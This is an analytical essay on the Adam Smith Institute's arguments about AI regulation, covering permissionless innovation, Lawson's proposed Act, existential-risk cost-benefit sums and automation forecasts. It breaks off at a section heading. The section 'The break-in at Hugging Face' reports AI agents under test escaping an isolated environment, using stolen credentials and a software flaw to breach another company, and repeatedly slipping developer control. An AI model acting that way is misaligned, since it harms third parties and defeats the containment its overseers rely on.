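# The Adam Smith Institute on AI Regulation

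## The Institute, its writings on AI and the precautionary principle

The Adam Smith Institute is a free-market think tank in London. Since 2020, and in at least one earlier blog post, its writers have argued that Britain should let people build and use artificial intelligence by default, and that government should intervene only against serious, demonstrated harm. In 2023, two authors took a more cautious position in a paper for the Institute. They accepted that a future AI system might endanger humanity, and they asked for mandatory outside audits of the largest training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable models.

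Madsen Pirie, Eamonn Butler and Stuart Butler founded the Institute in 1977 with help from Antony Fisher of the Institute of Economic Affairs, an older think tank of similar outlook. This account comes from *Adam Smith Institute*, a critical profile by DeSmog, a news site that investigates opponents of climate policy. The Institute says it made its reputation with early work on privatisation, deregulation and tax reform, and claims to have been one of the key drivers of the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s. Its critics largely agree that it was influential. DeSmog counts it among the three think tanks that the Thatcher government chiefly relied on for policy advice. It also cites an internal report in which the tobacco company Philip Morris credited the Institute with proposals that became law, including deregulated city buses, privately run prisons and a top income tax rate of 40 per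 cent.

The Institute says it works on two timescales. In the long run it tries to shift opinion, mostly through books, events and student programmes. In the short run it offers ministers policies that are "radical and reasonable", meaning bold but achievable for a politician with some courage. The AI papers take the short-run approach, with proposals as specific as new public bodies and, in one case, the title of an Act of Parliament.

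The Adam Smith Institute remains small, and its *Our People* page lists eleven people. Pirie is president, Eamonn Butler is director, and James Lawson is chairman. Lawson wrote the Institute's 2020 paper on AI, *These are the droids you’re looking for*, when he was a fellow there. He was also a business adviser and had been Chief AI Evangelist at DataRobot, an AI software company, and he disclosed that career in the paper.

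### Funding and its critics

The Institute writes on its donations page, *Support the free society*, that it does not "take a penny from government" and relies on private supporters. On an older version of its website, which DeSmog quotes from a 2011 archive, it wrote that most of its money came from individuals and the rest from foundations, businesses and book sales. Neither statement identifies a donor.

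Some financial figures are public because the Institute raises money for a linked charity, the Adam Smith Research Trust, which holds the copyright in Lawson's paper. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview* shows that the Trust received £287,785 and spent £324,052 in the year to September 2024. The Commission's *Financial history* shows that the Trust spent more than it received in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024. The Trust's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists Lawson as the sole trustee. These figures cover only the Trust, so they are a poor measure of the Institute's total funds.

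Groups that rate think tanks on openness about their funding have repeatedly given the Institute low marks. In 2016 Transparify called it "highly opaque" and placed it among four British think tanks that refused to reveal their donors, according to *Adam Smith Institute*, a profile on TobaccoTactics, a site that monitors the tobacco industry. The news organisation openDemocracy runs *Who Funds You?*, which grades think tanks from A to E. The Institute received an E in 2019 and again in openDemocracy's 2022 audit, and DeSmog reports that it still had an E in December 2023.

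A low grade from openDemocracy shows only that an organisation discloses little about its funding. The raters assess what it publishes and concede that they cannot check whether it is true. In a 2017 LSE blog post, Transparify's reviewers argued that think tanks which hide their donors usually have something to hide, citing undisclosed tobacco money that the Institute and two others had received. A 2013 *Observer* investigation, cited by DeSmog, put the sums received by the Institute and the Institute of Economic Affairs at tens of thousands of pounds. The Institute strongly opposed tobacco control, so this is one documented case of an industry funding a think tank that argued against regulating it.

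These profiles report nothing comparable for AI. DeSmog's table of donations, built largely from American tax filings, totals about $1.6 million. About 90 per cent of that came from the John Templeton Foundation, and the table lists no AI company. Two Conservative peers gave another £60,000 between 2019 and 2024. But such a table would probably miss direct donations from a British company, and the Institute's statement that it takes no public money does not answer its critics' question about private money. It is not known who pays for the AI work, or whether anyone pays for it specifically. That is a reason to check the arguments with some care, though it does not make any of them wrong.

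### The writings on AI

The Institute's output on AI consists of two long papers and a scatter of short pieces. Several of the blog posts are undated.

- 2017, probably August: *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation*, an unsigned post against precaution. It answers a column by the physicist Mark Buchanan that Asharq Al-Awsat (2017) ran on 17 August.
- 2020: Lawson's paper, on jobs and the case for allowing AI by default, with a companion article in City A.M., *Don’t let the doom-mongers stand in the way of our robot-driven future*.
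- 2023: a paper by Connor Axiotes and Eddie Bolland (2023) on superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Undated: Madsen Pirie's *Bring on AI*, a call for governments to enable AI and not to control it.
- Undated: Tim Worstall's *You can’t plan in the face of ignorance*, on why no planner can know what work people will do once machines take over their present tasks.
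- Undated: Worstall's *This means Britain is doing better, not worse, from AI*, which blames bureaucracy for job losses that a Morgan Stanley survey had put down to AI.
- Undated: Worstall's *Sadiq Khan means ministers must do less, right?*, in which growth and fewer rules are the cure for technological unemployment.
- March 2026: *What would Adam Smith make of the AI revolution?*, an article by one of the Institute's co-founders for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*.

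AI is an occasional subject for the Institute, despite its place in the mission statement. Shortly before June 2026, the *Adam Smith Institute* page on Smart Thinking, a site that gathers British think-tank research, listed fourteen recent reports by the Institute. They covered sanctions, planning, taxes, vaping and nightlife, among other things, and none was about AI. None of the eight articles from November 2025 to January 2026 on the Institute's *In The Media* page was about AI either. The two papers are therefore the main sources for its position on AI. Worstall's posts are quick replies to newspaper stories, a few hundred words each, and it would be unfair to read them as worked-out policy.

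### Who speaks for the Institute

Lawson's paper has two disclaimers. A notice on the copyright page separates the paper from its publisher, stating that the views are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect any views held by the publisher or copyright owner". In the acknowledgements, Lawson distances the paper from his employers and clients by adding that he wrote it in a personal capacity.

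The Institute's press office was less careful in the press release for the paper, *Embrace AI to kickstart 4th industrial revolution*, which presents parts of the argument as the Institute's own and leaves the note about personal capacity to the foot. For instance, it says that "The Adam Smith Institute argues" for embracing higher output first and redistributing afterwards if necessary. Journalists who read only the release could fairly have reported the argument as the Institute's view.

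It is also unclear whether the 2023 paper speaks for the Institute. Axiotes and Bolland open their introduction in the Institute's name, stating that its default is to welcome transformational technologies. But according to their author notes, Axiotes was a former director of communications at the Institute who was working for Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Bolland was a former research assistant in his first year as an undergraduate at Oxford.

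The Institute has said little about AI purely in its own voice. On its mission page, it asks for a business environment that "encourages ambition, from Artificial Intelligence to aerospace". In its Smart Thinking profile, it wants laws under which new technologies can reach the market "safely, successfully and rapidly". Neither phrase is specific enough to determine whether a particular AI system should need a licence.

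The individual writers disagree about how much the state should do. Pirie suggests innovation grants, national computing centres and rules "focused on transparency and safety", but concludes that the best policy might be to "stand back and let it run riot". Lawson warns governments against picking winners. Axiotes and Bolland would require third-party audits, meaning tests by a body independent of the developer, for the largest and riskiest training runs. It is therefore more accurate to speak of what Lawson argued in 2020 or what Axiotes and Bolland proposed in 2023 than of "the Institute's position on AI". Lawson later became chairman, which makes his paper a better guide to the leadership's instincts than a fellow's paper would normally be, but does not turn a disclaimed paper into Institute policy.

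### Precaution and permission

Most of these writers oppose the precautionary principle, the rule that government should restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe enough. People use the name for demands of very different strength, and much of the argument over AI depends on which one they mean.

Under the weak form of the principle, a government may act on a plausible danger before anyone has proved it real. It need not act, and it may weigh the drawbacks of acting. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who must prove that it is safe before going ahead. How harsh this is depends on the standard of proof, since a developer can often show that a product is safe enough for its purpose, but hardly any could show that it will never hurt anyone.

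Permissionless innovation takes the opposite default and allows new technology unless somebody has shown a serious harm. Lawson cites a 2016 book of that title by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. He would exempt AI from regulations and restrictions until there is "a genuine proven need for intervention", and would have government intervene only where clearly necessary to avoid serious harm. He accepts that this carries risks, and writes that government should deal with problems promptly when they occur.

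Suppose a company has written software that looks for early lung cancer in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from two hospitals, but nobody yet knows how it will do on scans from older machines or on patients unlike those in the test.

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the company has to prove that the software is safe before any hospital relies on it. If the evidence is inconclusive, hospitals can't use it. Under permissionless innovation, a hospital may start using the software immediately and keep using it unless the regulator or an injured patient produces conclusive evidence that it is unsafe. Under the weak form, a regulator could require a radiologist to look at every scan as well, or require hospitals to report missed tumours, without first proving that the software misses any. But the company would not have to prove in advance that the software is safe.

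The two defaults therefore differ most while the facts are unclear. During that period, precaution harms patients whose cancers the software would have caught, while permissionless innovation harms those whose cancers it misses. A missed tumour may take years to show, so the proof that would justify stepping in can arrive late. Patients whose cancers the software misses can at least go to court. Lawson relies on that kind of remedy, naming tort law, contract and insurance as checks that worked during the Industrial Revolution, although the Act he proposes would also limit liabilities.

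Medicine is also a field where developers already need approval for many products. Lawson observes that in highly regulated fields the existing rules will prevent or hinder AI by default. Permissionless innovation would therefore be a much bigger step for the X-ray software, where it would mean lifting rules that already apply, than for a holiday-planning chatbot, where it would mostly mean not writing new ones.

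Lawson argues against a strong form of the precautionary principle. He first describes the principle as a guide to anticipating harm and taking preventive measures, but then adds that it implies the proponent must establish that an activity "will not cause harm before proceeding". He objects to this second, very demanding version, which he argues leads to outlawing applications of AI or penalising them with measures such as robot taxes. The robot tax is an odd example, since a tax on automation does not require anyone to prove that anything is safe.

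The unsigned post of 2017 goes further and rejects a position close to the weak form. Buchanan had written that humanity handles new technology by exploring the possible bad consequences with everyone affected and agreeing on ways to reduce them, which puts no burden of proof on inventors. The post argues that societies have never worked this way and that no technology would ever reach the public if they did. It holds that people should be free to try everything, and that remedies should be considered "only if actual harm to others is proven".

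Lawson does not go that far, because a regulator might show a "proven need" for intervention from a near miss or laboratory tests, without a proven injury. Still, his conclusion goes further than his criticism. He argues against making developers prove that their products are harmless, but concludes that government should hold back until it has proved a need to act. Someone who holds the weak form can accept the criticism and reject the conclusion. They would let the X-ray software into hospitals without proof of safety, but would have the hospitals report its mistakes from the first day.

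## The argument for allowing AI by default

James Lawson makes the fullest case for permissionless innovation in the last chapter of his 2020 paper. Most of the paper is about work, and the disaster he mainly considers is mass unemployment. In his introduction, Lawson mentions warnings by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk of a threat to humanity, but he moves on to job losses as the more realistic worry. His approach therefore suits harms that build up slowly and that government can repair afterwards, but it is much less clear that it suits other kinds of harm.

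### Lawson's reasoning

Lawson grants that precaution may help a country avoid the worst outcomes, but he is certain that it rules out the best ones. If entrepreneurs must first prove a product harmless, they will start fewer firms, and productivity and wages will grow more slowly. These losses are easy to overlook, and Lawson opens the chapter with a passage from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist, on the seen and unseen effects of a law. For example, if a rule keeps X-ray software out of hospitals, the patients it would have saved never find out, whereas a tumour the software misses harms an identifiable patient and may lead to a lawsuit.

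Lawson then argues that British restraint would not stop AI, because other countries would keep developing it. Their firms would sell better and cheaper goods, and British scientists and founders might leave to join them. This is a good argument against protecting British jobs by holding the technology back. It is weaker against rules on how people use AI in Britain, since a rule for British hospitals protects British patients whatever hospitals abroad do. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his certainty about the best case. If AI advances abroad anyway, Britain can import the results, so British caution would delay the benefits without ruling them out. Lawson does say that pioneers gain more than followers, but that only affects how much Britain would lose by waiting.

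Lawson also argues that officials are badly placed to judge new technology because they tend to understand it imperfectly and miss its benefits. He adds that a harm that seems to come from AI may come from the older way of doing things, that a ban can drive an application underground, and that sudden restrictions frighten investors. All of this is plausible, but official ignorance doesn't clearly favour either default, because officials who know too little to write a good rule can't be confident that no rule is needed.

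Lawson proposes instead to deal with harms as they appear, through courts, contracts, insurance, self-regulation and social pressure. One of his two historical examples is the Industrial Revolution, when, he writes, judges worked out most of the necessary rules case by case, and the statutes that Parliament did pass were narrow and generally came after the inventions. However, the delay could be long, as Parliament did not appoint factory inspectors until 1833, decades after the first cotton mills opened.

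His other example is the internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that it was illegal to send email for profit over ARPAnet, the American government network from which the internet grew. In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the internet to the public and called for a "minimalist" approach to regulating online commerce. Congress also passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawson thinks many online firms could not have existed without it.

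The two examples support different policies. In his account of the Industrial Revolution, injured people could sue, and the threat of lawsuits made prior approval less necessary. Section 230 instead blocked a class of lawsuits. That may have been right for websites, but someone who relies on the courts to catch harms can't also cite a law that blocks lawsuits as proof that the system works.

Much of this reasoning comes from Adam Thierer, and Lawson's own contribution was to turn an American argument into proposals for the British government. Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He had already argued there that a society which bases policy on worst cases will never see the best outcomes. He also preferred the common law to regulators, demanded cost-benefit analysis and used the internet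 as his main example of success. Lawson took the ARPAnet quotation from him. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer applied the same default to AI, citing the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation had slowed learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Two weeks later he spoke at the Institute's London office, where he had once worked, and Lawson introduced him.

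### The Office and the Act

Lawson proposes an independent Office for Removing Barriers to Artificial Intelligence, with £5 million in funding and a legal basis in an "Unleashing Artificial Intelligence Act". The Act would make permissionless innovation the legal default. The Office would look for rules in existing law and new legislation that hold AI back. Lawson defines red tape as regulation beyond the minimum needed for aims such as safety, so he would keep some rules. He would also make it easier for AI specialists and entrepreneurs to immigrate.

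Earlier governments promised to scrap two regulations for each new one, but he writes that they failed because the policy "lacked the teeth" to remove rules. This is why he wants a permanent Office, though it would probably have no more power than the policy did. He compares it to the National Audit Office and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which influence government by publishing analysis. Its main task would also be analysis, and ministers could ignore its reports. Its job would also be one-sided, because he asks it to find the barriers to AI and assigns nobody to look for the harms.

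The Act might also clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. Lawson took the idea of a general AI law from Estonia, which considered a single law on AI liability in all sectors but decided it did not need one. He wants such a law partly to give firms certainty, and complains that British rules on driverless cars left it unclear who would be liable after a collision. Clearer liability would help victims as well as firms. But Lawson also wants the law to limit liabilities, and the tighter the limit, the less developers have to fear from the courts that are supposed to replace the regulator.

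Lawson leaves room for intervention. He says government should not use prohibitions, fines, threats or licensing "except in the extreme", and should support any intervention with a cost-benefit analysis that includes unseen losses. He also wants officials to test policies on a small scale before committing to large plans. He never defines "the extreme", so a minister who thought a particular AI system extremely dangerous could accept the whole framework and still require a licence for it.

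In *Bring on AI*, on the Adam Smith Institute website, Madsen Pirie takes a freer tone but wants the state to do more. He would replace uniform rules with outcome-based regulation, under which government sets the result a firm must achieve and the firm chooses the method. He suggests grants, national computing centres and open public data, and wants government departments to be early customers. Lawson, by contrast, saw little evidence that more state funding for AI would pay for itself. Pirie also wants regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products safely before full release, and quicker approval in healthcare, transport and finance, though firms would still need permission. His closing line about letting AI "run riot" is hard to reconcile with these proposals, which are probably a better guide to what he would support.

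### Driverless cars

Lawson illustrates his cost-benefit test with a future in which driverless vehicles are 99 per cent safer than human drivers. People would still die in accidents, and he argues that it would be foolish to ban the vehicles after the first death.

TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports from official statistics that 1,538 people died on the roads of Great Britain in 2025. If driverless vehicles replaced all human driving and deaths fell by 99 per cent, about 15 people would die each year, over 1,500 fewer. In that case, a ban would mean about four more deaths a day. The actual reduction would depend on how quickly people switched and how many deaths better driving can prevent, but preventing even a tenth as many deaths would be a very large benefit.

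The example assumes that the cars' safety record is already known, but establishing it would take a great deal of driving. Britain has about four road deaths per billion vehicle miles, or one every 250 million miles. A driverless fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 750 million miles without killing anyone. A developer would therefore need to cover roughly that distance without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars were less deadly than human drivers. A strict precautionary rule would never let it drive those miles on public roads, while permissionless innovation would allow the test but expose the public to its risks.

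A regulator that collected injury reports could learn whether a driverless fleet was dangerous much sooner than from deaths alone, because more than 80 people were injured for every person killed on British roads in 2025. The cars could stay on the road while it gathered the reports. Lawson's example is a good argument against banning a technology because of one accident, but it gives no reason to object to compulsory accident reports.

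### Harm that cannot be undone

A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but the case for waiting to regulate until problems appear is much weaker when the first serious mistake might be permanent. The extreme example is existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills humanity or permanently ends its prospects. Lawson's cost-benefit test can still account for this risk, at least in principle.

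Suppose that delaying AI for a year would leave a £3 trillion economy permanently 1 per cent smaller, a loss of £30 billion every year. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, which makes money count for less the later it comes, those losses are worth about £860 billion today (£30 billion ÷ 0.035). Now suppose that a catastrophe would kill 69 million people, roughly the population of the United Kingdom. At £2 million per life, the loss would be £138 trillion. On these figures, the delay is worth its cost if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points (£860 billion ÷ £138 trillion).

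All of these inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how long the economic loss lasts:

| What a year's delay costs | Value today | Cut in risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of output, for one year | £29 billion | 0.02 percentage points |
| 1 per cent of output, for ten years | £250 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 per cent of output, for good | £860 billion | 0.6 percentage points |
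| 1 per cent of output, for good, in an economy growing by 1.5 per cent a year | £1.5 trillion | 1.1 percentage points |

The required cut is in percentage points, so the starting risk also matters. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a delay that permanently costs £860 billion needs to remove only about a sixteenth of that risk to be worthwhile. If the chance is half a per cent, the same delay would cost too much even if it removed the risk entirely.

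The sum leaves out everyone outside Britain and everyone not yet born, and including them would make delay look better. It also leaves out people who would die because useful technology came late. That omission may matter less than it seems, since a year without Lawson's driverless cars would mean about 1,500 more deaths, or £3 billion at the same value per life, though a year without a major medical advance could mean far more. The most serious gap is that nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. The risk might fall if developers spent the year on safety research, but it would hardly change if Britain paused alone.

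Even so, the calculation shows a conflict between two of Lawson's principles. He wants government to wait for a proven need before it intervenes, and to compare costs with benefits. But a cost-benefit analysis does not require proof of harm, and can justify action against a catastrophe that probably won't happen if the catastrophe is bad enough and the action helps. The two principles lead to the same policy on driverless cars, but may not when the harm is irreversible.

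Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was criticizing the editors of *Nature*, who had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he does not discuss the Institute. He uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. In 1986 engineers said that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, he suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

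Thierer also makes an exception for catastrophe, but a much narrower one. He accepts at least a light form of precaution where a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His examples are government limits on the possession of uranium and bazookas. In a table he adds that the harm should be highly probable. Price would reject that condition, because he thinks grave harms deserve attention even at low probabilities.

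Price and Thierer are partly addressing different questions, since Price is asking when to take a risk seriously and Thierer is asking when to regulate. On the illustrative figures above, removing a one-in-10-million chance of losing £138 trillion is worth about £14 million. That would pay for some research and monitoring, but is far too little to justify a year's delay. Thierer's condition is still too strict, even for regulation. Catastrophe is not highly probable at a 2 per cent risk, yet if a delay could cut that risk to 1 per cent, the benefit would exceed the cost in three of the four cases in the table and nearly match it in the fourth.

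Defenders of permissionless innovation can reply that a rule may not lower the risk. Thierer quotes Frank Cross of the University of Texas, who warns that efforts to remove one risk create others. Lawson's point about foreign competition also supports this reply, since British caution would not protect Britain from a catastrophe that began abroad. This is a strong objection to a British pause, but a weaker one to rules that many countries adopt together or to light requirements such as incident reporting.

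They can also reply that rules protect established companies. Thierer writes that incumbents often exploit fears of new technology to defend their older products, and Pirie expects vested interests to lobby for control of AI. A licence that costs every firm the same is easier for a large firm to afford. But this effect depends on whom a rule covers, and a rule that applied only to the largest developers would put most of the burden on incumbents.

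### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The incident is a useful test of the view that government should act once somebody has shown harm.

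The legal response took about four months. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous.

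Some of this supports Lawson. The state brought its case under general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, so it did not need a new AI law. The damage was also repairable, and the response was roughly how trial and error should work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating the attack and putting things right, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

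But the remedy came after the harm, and the state alleges there were earlier chances to prevent it. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court would still have to decide whether the allegations are true and whether the alleged conduct broke the law.

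If they are true, they show a weakness in relying on courts, because outsiders can't sue over a near miss they never hear about. A duty to report escapes might have alerted a regulator earlier, although it wouldn't have helped with escapes that OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. Getting the facts afterwards has also been difficult. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

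The break-in probably meets Lawson's standard. After July 2026 a government could cite a real attack on a company as its proven need for rules on how developers contain the models they test. The argument would then be about what those rules should cost. OpenAI's defence makes general rules look more attractive than a single lawsuit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state appears to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If all the labs have this problem, a judgment against OpenAI would directly bind only one of them.

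## The evidence on jobs, growth and the cost of rules

Permissionless innovation is easier to defend if AI leaves people with work and makes the country much richer, and if regulation would badly hold it back. Lawson makes the case on jobs, and in 2023 Connor Axiotes and Eddie Bolland supplied figures on growth and European rules. Some of their best-known figures don't measure what they appear to.

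### The Luddite fallacy

Lawson thinks most predictions of mass unemployment rest on the Luddite fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so that automating one removes it for good. The name comes from English textile workers who smashed knitting machines in the early nineteenth century. When a machine makes something more cheaply, customers have money left over and firms earn more, and their spending creates work elsewhere. In 1871 about a million people in England and Wales were agricultural labourers. Fewer than 100,000 are today, and the rest of the workforce has moved into other jobs.

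He also cites a Deloitte study of fifteen years of British employment, which counted 800,000 lost jobs and 3.5 million new ones that paid about £10,000 a year more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because care work, nursing and teaching were among the jobs that grew most, and an ageing population and public spending probably explain much of that growth.

The historical record is still good evidence that automation need not cause lasting mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about the people whose jobs disappear, as Lawson acknowledges. Power looms impoverished handloom weavers, and he expects self-driving lorries could do the same to many of Britain's 300,000 lorry drivers, since taxis and delivery vans may go driverless too. Economic historians also disagree about wages. Robert Allen found that they stagnated between 1780 and 1840, while Gregory Clark's data show real wages rising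 by 82 per cent between 1770 and 1860, though that is only about 0.7 per cent a year.

It is also easy to read too much into the fallacy. The number of jobs isn't fixed, but that doesn't mean enough new ones will appear, or that employers will want people to do them.

### Forecasts of automation

Lawson estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of UK work is at high risk of automation. The estimate rests largely on a method that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford devised in 2013. They discussed 70 occupations with machine learning researchers, then used American data on the features of each job to estimate the risk for 702 occupations. They concluded that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk, and that jobs needing dexterity, originality or persuasion were safer.

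Deloitte and the Bank of England applied the same method to Britain and got 35 per cent, while PwC built on it and got 30 per cent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Two studies linked to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, paid more attention to the tasks within each job and put the British figure at 10 and 12 per cent. When Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, who had found 12 per cent, reran their model on a British skills survey, the result fell to 3 per cent. Lawson reports this disagreement openly but still repeats 30 to 40 per cent in his conclusion.

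He gives several reasons not to read these figures as a forecast of job losses. Experts had to guess which work machines could do. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a worker who hands some of them to a machine may spend the time doing the others better. The studies also give no firm dates, and most leave out the jobs that new technology creates. Frey and Osborne later wrote that they had estimated the potential scope of automation and had not predicted an "employment apocalypse".

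All this is reasonable, but the method can also underestimate what can be automated. Frey and Osborne treated the skills needed to compose music as a barrier to automation. In *Automation Anxiety*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2025) listed composing music among the things machines now do, along with drafting contracts and designing buildings. A list of barriers from 2013 probably understates what AI can automate, even if the resulting percentages overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

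### Four scenarios

Since nobody can forecast the number of losses, Lawson asks governments to prepare for four scenarios. They depend on AI's net effect on the number of jobs and on how quickly the labour market adapts:

| | Labour market adapts quickly | Labour market adapts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI creates more jobs than it destroys** | Mass prosperity | Majority winners, concentrated losers |
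| **AI destroys more jobs than it creates** | Displacement and renewal | Mass unemployment |

He thinks Britain will most likely become more prosperous, with some pockets of lasting unemployment. He cites the 2019 employment rate, which was the highest since 1971, and the World Economic Forum's ranking of Britain's labour market as the sixth most efficient in the world.

"Displacement and renewal" is the least convincing of the four scenarios. In it, most existing jobs disappear and AI destroys more jobs than it creates, yet most people soon find work because the labour market is flexible. Flexibility helps people move into vacancies, but it can't give everyone work if there are too few jobs. It could create some vacancies by letting wages fall until employers want to hire again, but then the problem would be low pay, which the matrix leaves out.

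### Susskind's objection

In *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind disputes this part of the optimistic case. He agrees that past automation created enough work. Machines replaced people at some tasks, but they also made the economy richer, which raised demand for people at other tasks, and this second effect was larger. He expects that to change as machines take on more and more tasks, a process he calls task encroachment. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and clients buy more of it, lawyers benefit only if they do the extra work, which AI may also do.

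Susskind's argument avoids the Luddite fallacy because he allows the amount of work to grow indefinitely and asks whether people will do it.

Lawson replied that Susskind simply assumes AI will become the best choice for new work, and that nothing about the AI of 2020 supported this. He wrote that believing a tipping point was near meant expecting the singularity (runaway technological growth) or something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any intellectual task). He saw many reasons to doubt that this would happen in our lifetimes, but did not give them. He put the burden of proof on the pessimists and advised governments to wait for data before taking extreme action.

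Lawson's argument about AI's limits has aged badly. His examples of future human work included teaching AI to detect sarcasm, which now seems unlikely to employ many people. According to Susskind, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all claim that within a decade they will build a system that outperforms people at every cognitive task. He points out that they have a financial interest in saying so. But the break-in at Hugging Face required skills that few human programmers have. General AI may or may not be close, but a government can no longer plan as if it were a lifetime away.

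The advice to wait for data has held up better so far. In his September 2025 lecture, Susskind himself saw few signs that AI was dramatically changing the number of jobs, and noted that unemployment was at record lows in many places. He worried more about the pay, quality and status of jobs. During the Industrial Revolution, he argues, machines turned skilled crafts such as hand weaving into low-skilled work, and pay suffered although productivity rose. Much of this would not show up in the unemployment rate, nor would people who gave up looking for work. A government that followed Lawson's advice would therefore also need to watch wages, labour force participation and the hiring of young people.

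Eamonn Butler restated the optimistic case in the *Spectator* in March 2026. He concedes that employment has fallen more sharply among young workers in fields exposed to AI, and that tens of thousands of AI-related layoffs were reported for 2025. But he cites a World Economic Forum forecast that the world will gain 170 million jobs by 2030 and lose 92 million. He concludes that governments should keep labour markets flexible and regulatory barriers low, and support retraining.

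The forecast is weak evidence for this. It relies on surveys, and a global net gain of 78 million jobs would not help a British graduate if the new jobs were in another country or needed different skills. Lawson was warier of the Forum's 2018 edition, which extrapolated from a sample to 133 million new jobs and 75 million losses by 2022. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' predictions were about as accurate as random guessing, which should lower confidence in optimistic forecasts as much as in pessimistic ones.

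### Worstall's two arguments

Tim Worstall argues that nobody should fear either a small or a large loss of jobs. He addresses small losses in *How disappointing, AI isn't going to make us all that much richer*, an undated reply to the Tony Blair Institute. The institute, another think tank, had estimated that AI might displace 1 to 3 million British workers in total, at a peak rate of 60,000 to 275,000 a year. Worstall answers that technology makes people richer by freeing them to do something else. He gives the example of tractors, which released the workers who now staff the National Health Service. He calls AI "a bit of a damp squib" if it frees only a couple of hundred thousand people.

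The general point is sound, but he uses the wrong number. A couple of hundred thousand is roughly the peak loss in one year. The total is 1 to 3 million, or 3 to 9 per cent of Britain's 33 million workers. If all the displaced workers moved to equally productive work, the economy would be roughly 3 to 9 per cent larger, which is a substantial gain. AI can also make people richer without displacing anyone. Software that helps a radiologist find more tumours is valuable even if the hospital employs just as many radiologists.

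In *You can't plan in the face of ignorance*, on the Adam Smith Institute website, he considers the opposite extreme. He writes that even if machines did everything and all the profits went to their owners, wages would rise by 200 per cent a year. He attributes this to an unnamed Nobel laureate, probably William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 economics prize and had modelled an "economic singularity" in which computers increasingly replace labour and growth accelerates.

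A standard model of this type shows where such a result comes from. Let output Y depend on machines K and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a sets the relative importance of machines, and ρ determines how easily firms can replace people with them. Economists usually express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If employers compete for workers, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

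wage = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ)

Wages therefore rise with output per worker, but more slowly if σ is above 1. If σ is 1.25, a 200 per cent rise in wages in one year, which would triple them, requires output per worker to almost quadruple (3^1.25 ≈ 3.9). Labour's share of income would fall by about a quarter that year, though workers would still be much better off. If wages tripled every year, a salary of £30,000 would pass £1.7 billion after ten years.

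The model produces soaring wages only while people can still add something that machines can't fully replace. As machines become near-perfect substitutes for people, σ becomes very large, 1/σ approaches zero, and wages stop rising no matter how fast output grows. If machines did everything, as Worstall supposes, wages need not rise at all. The model also assumes that energy, land and raw materials never limit production.

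He also argues that owners can make profits only if consumers buy what the machines produce. But the owners are consumers too, and could buy much of it themselves. Falling prices would help anyone with an income, as Lawson also argues, but someone with no wage, savings or benefits can't buy even very cheap goods. The two posts also leave out the middle case, in which AI displaces millions of people who then spend years in worse-paid work.

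### Growth of 7 per cent, or 30

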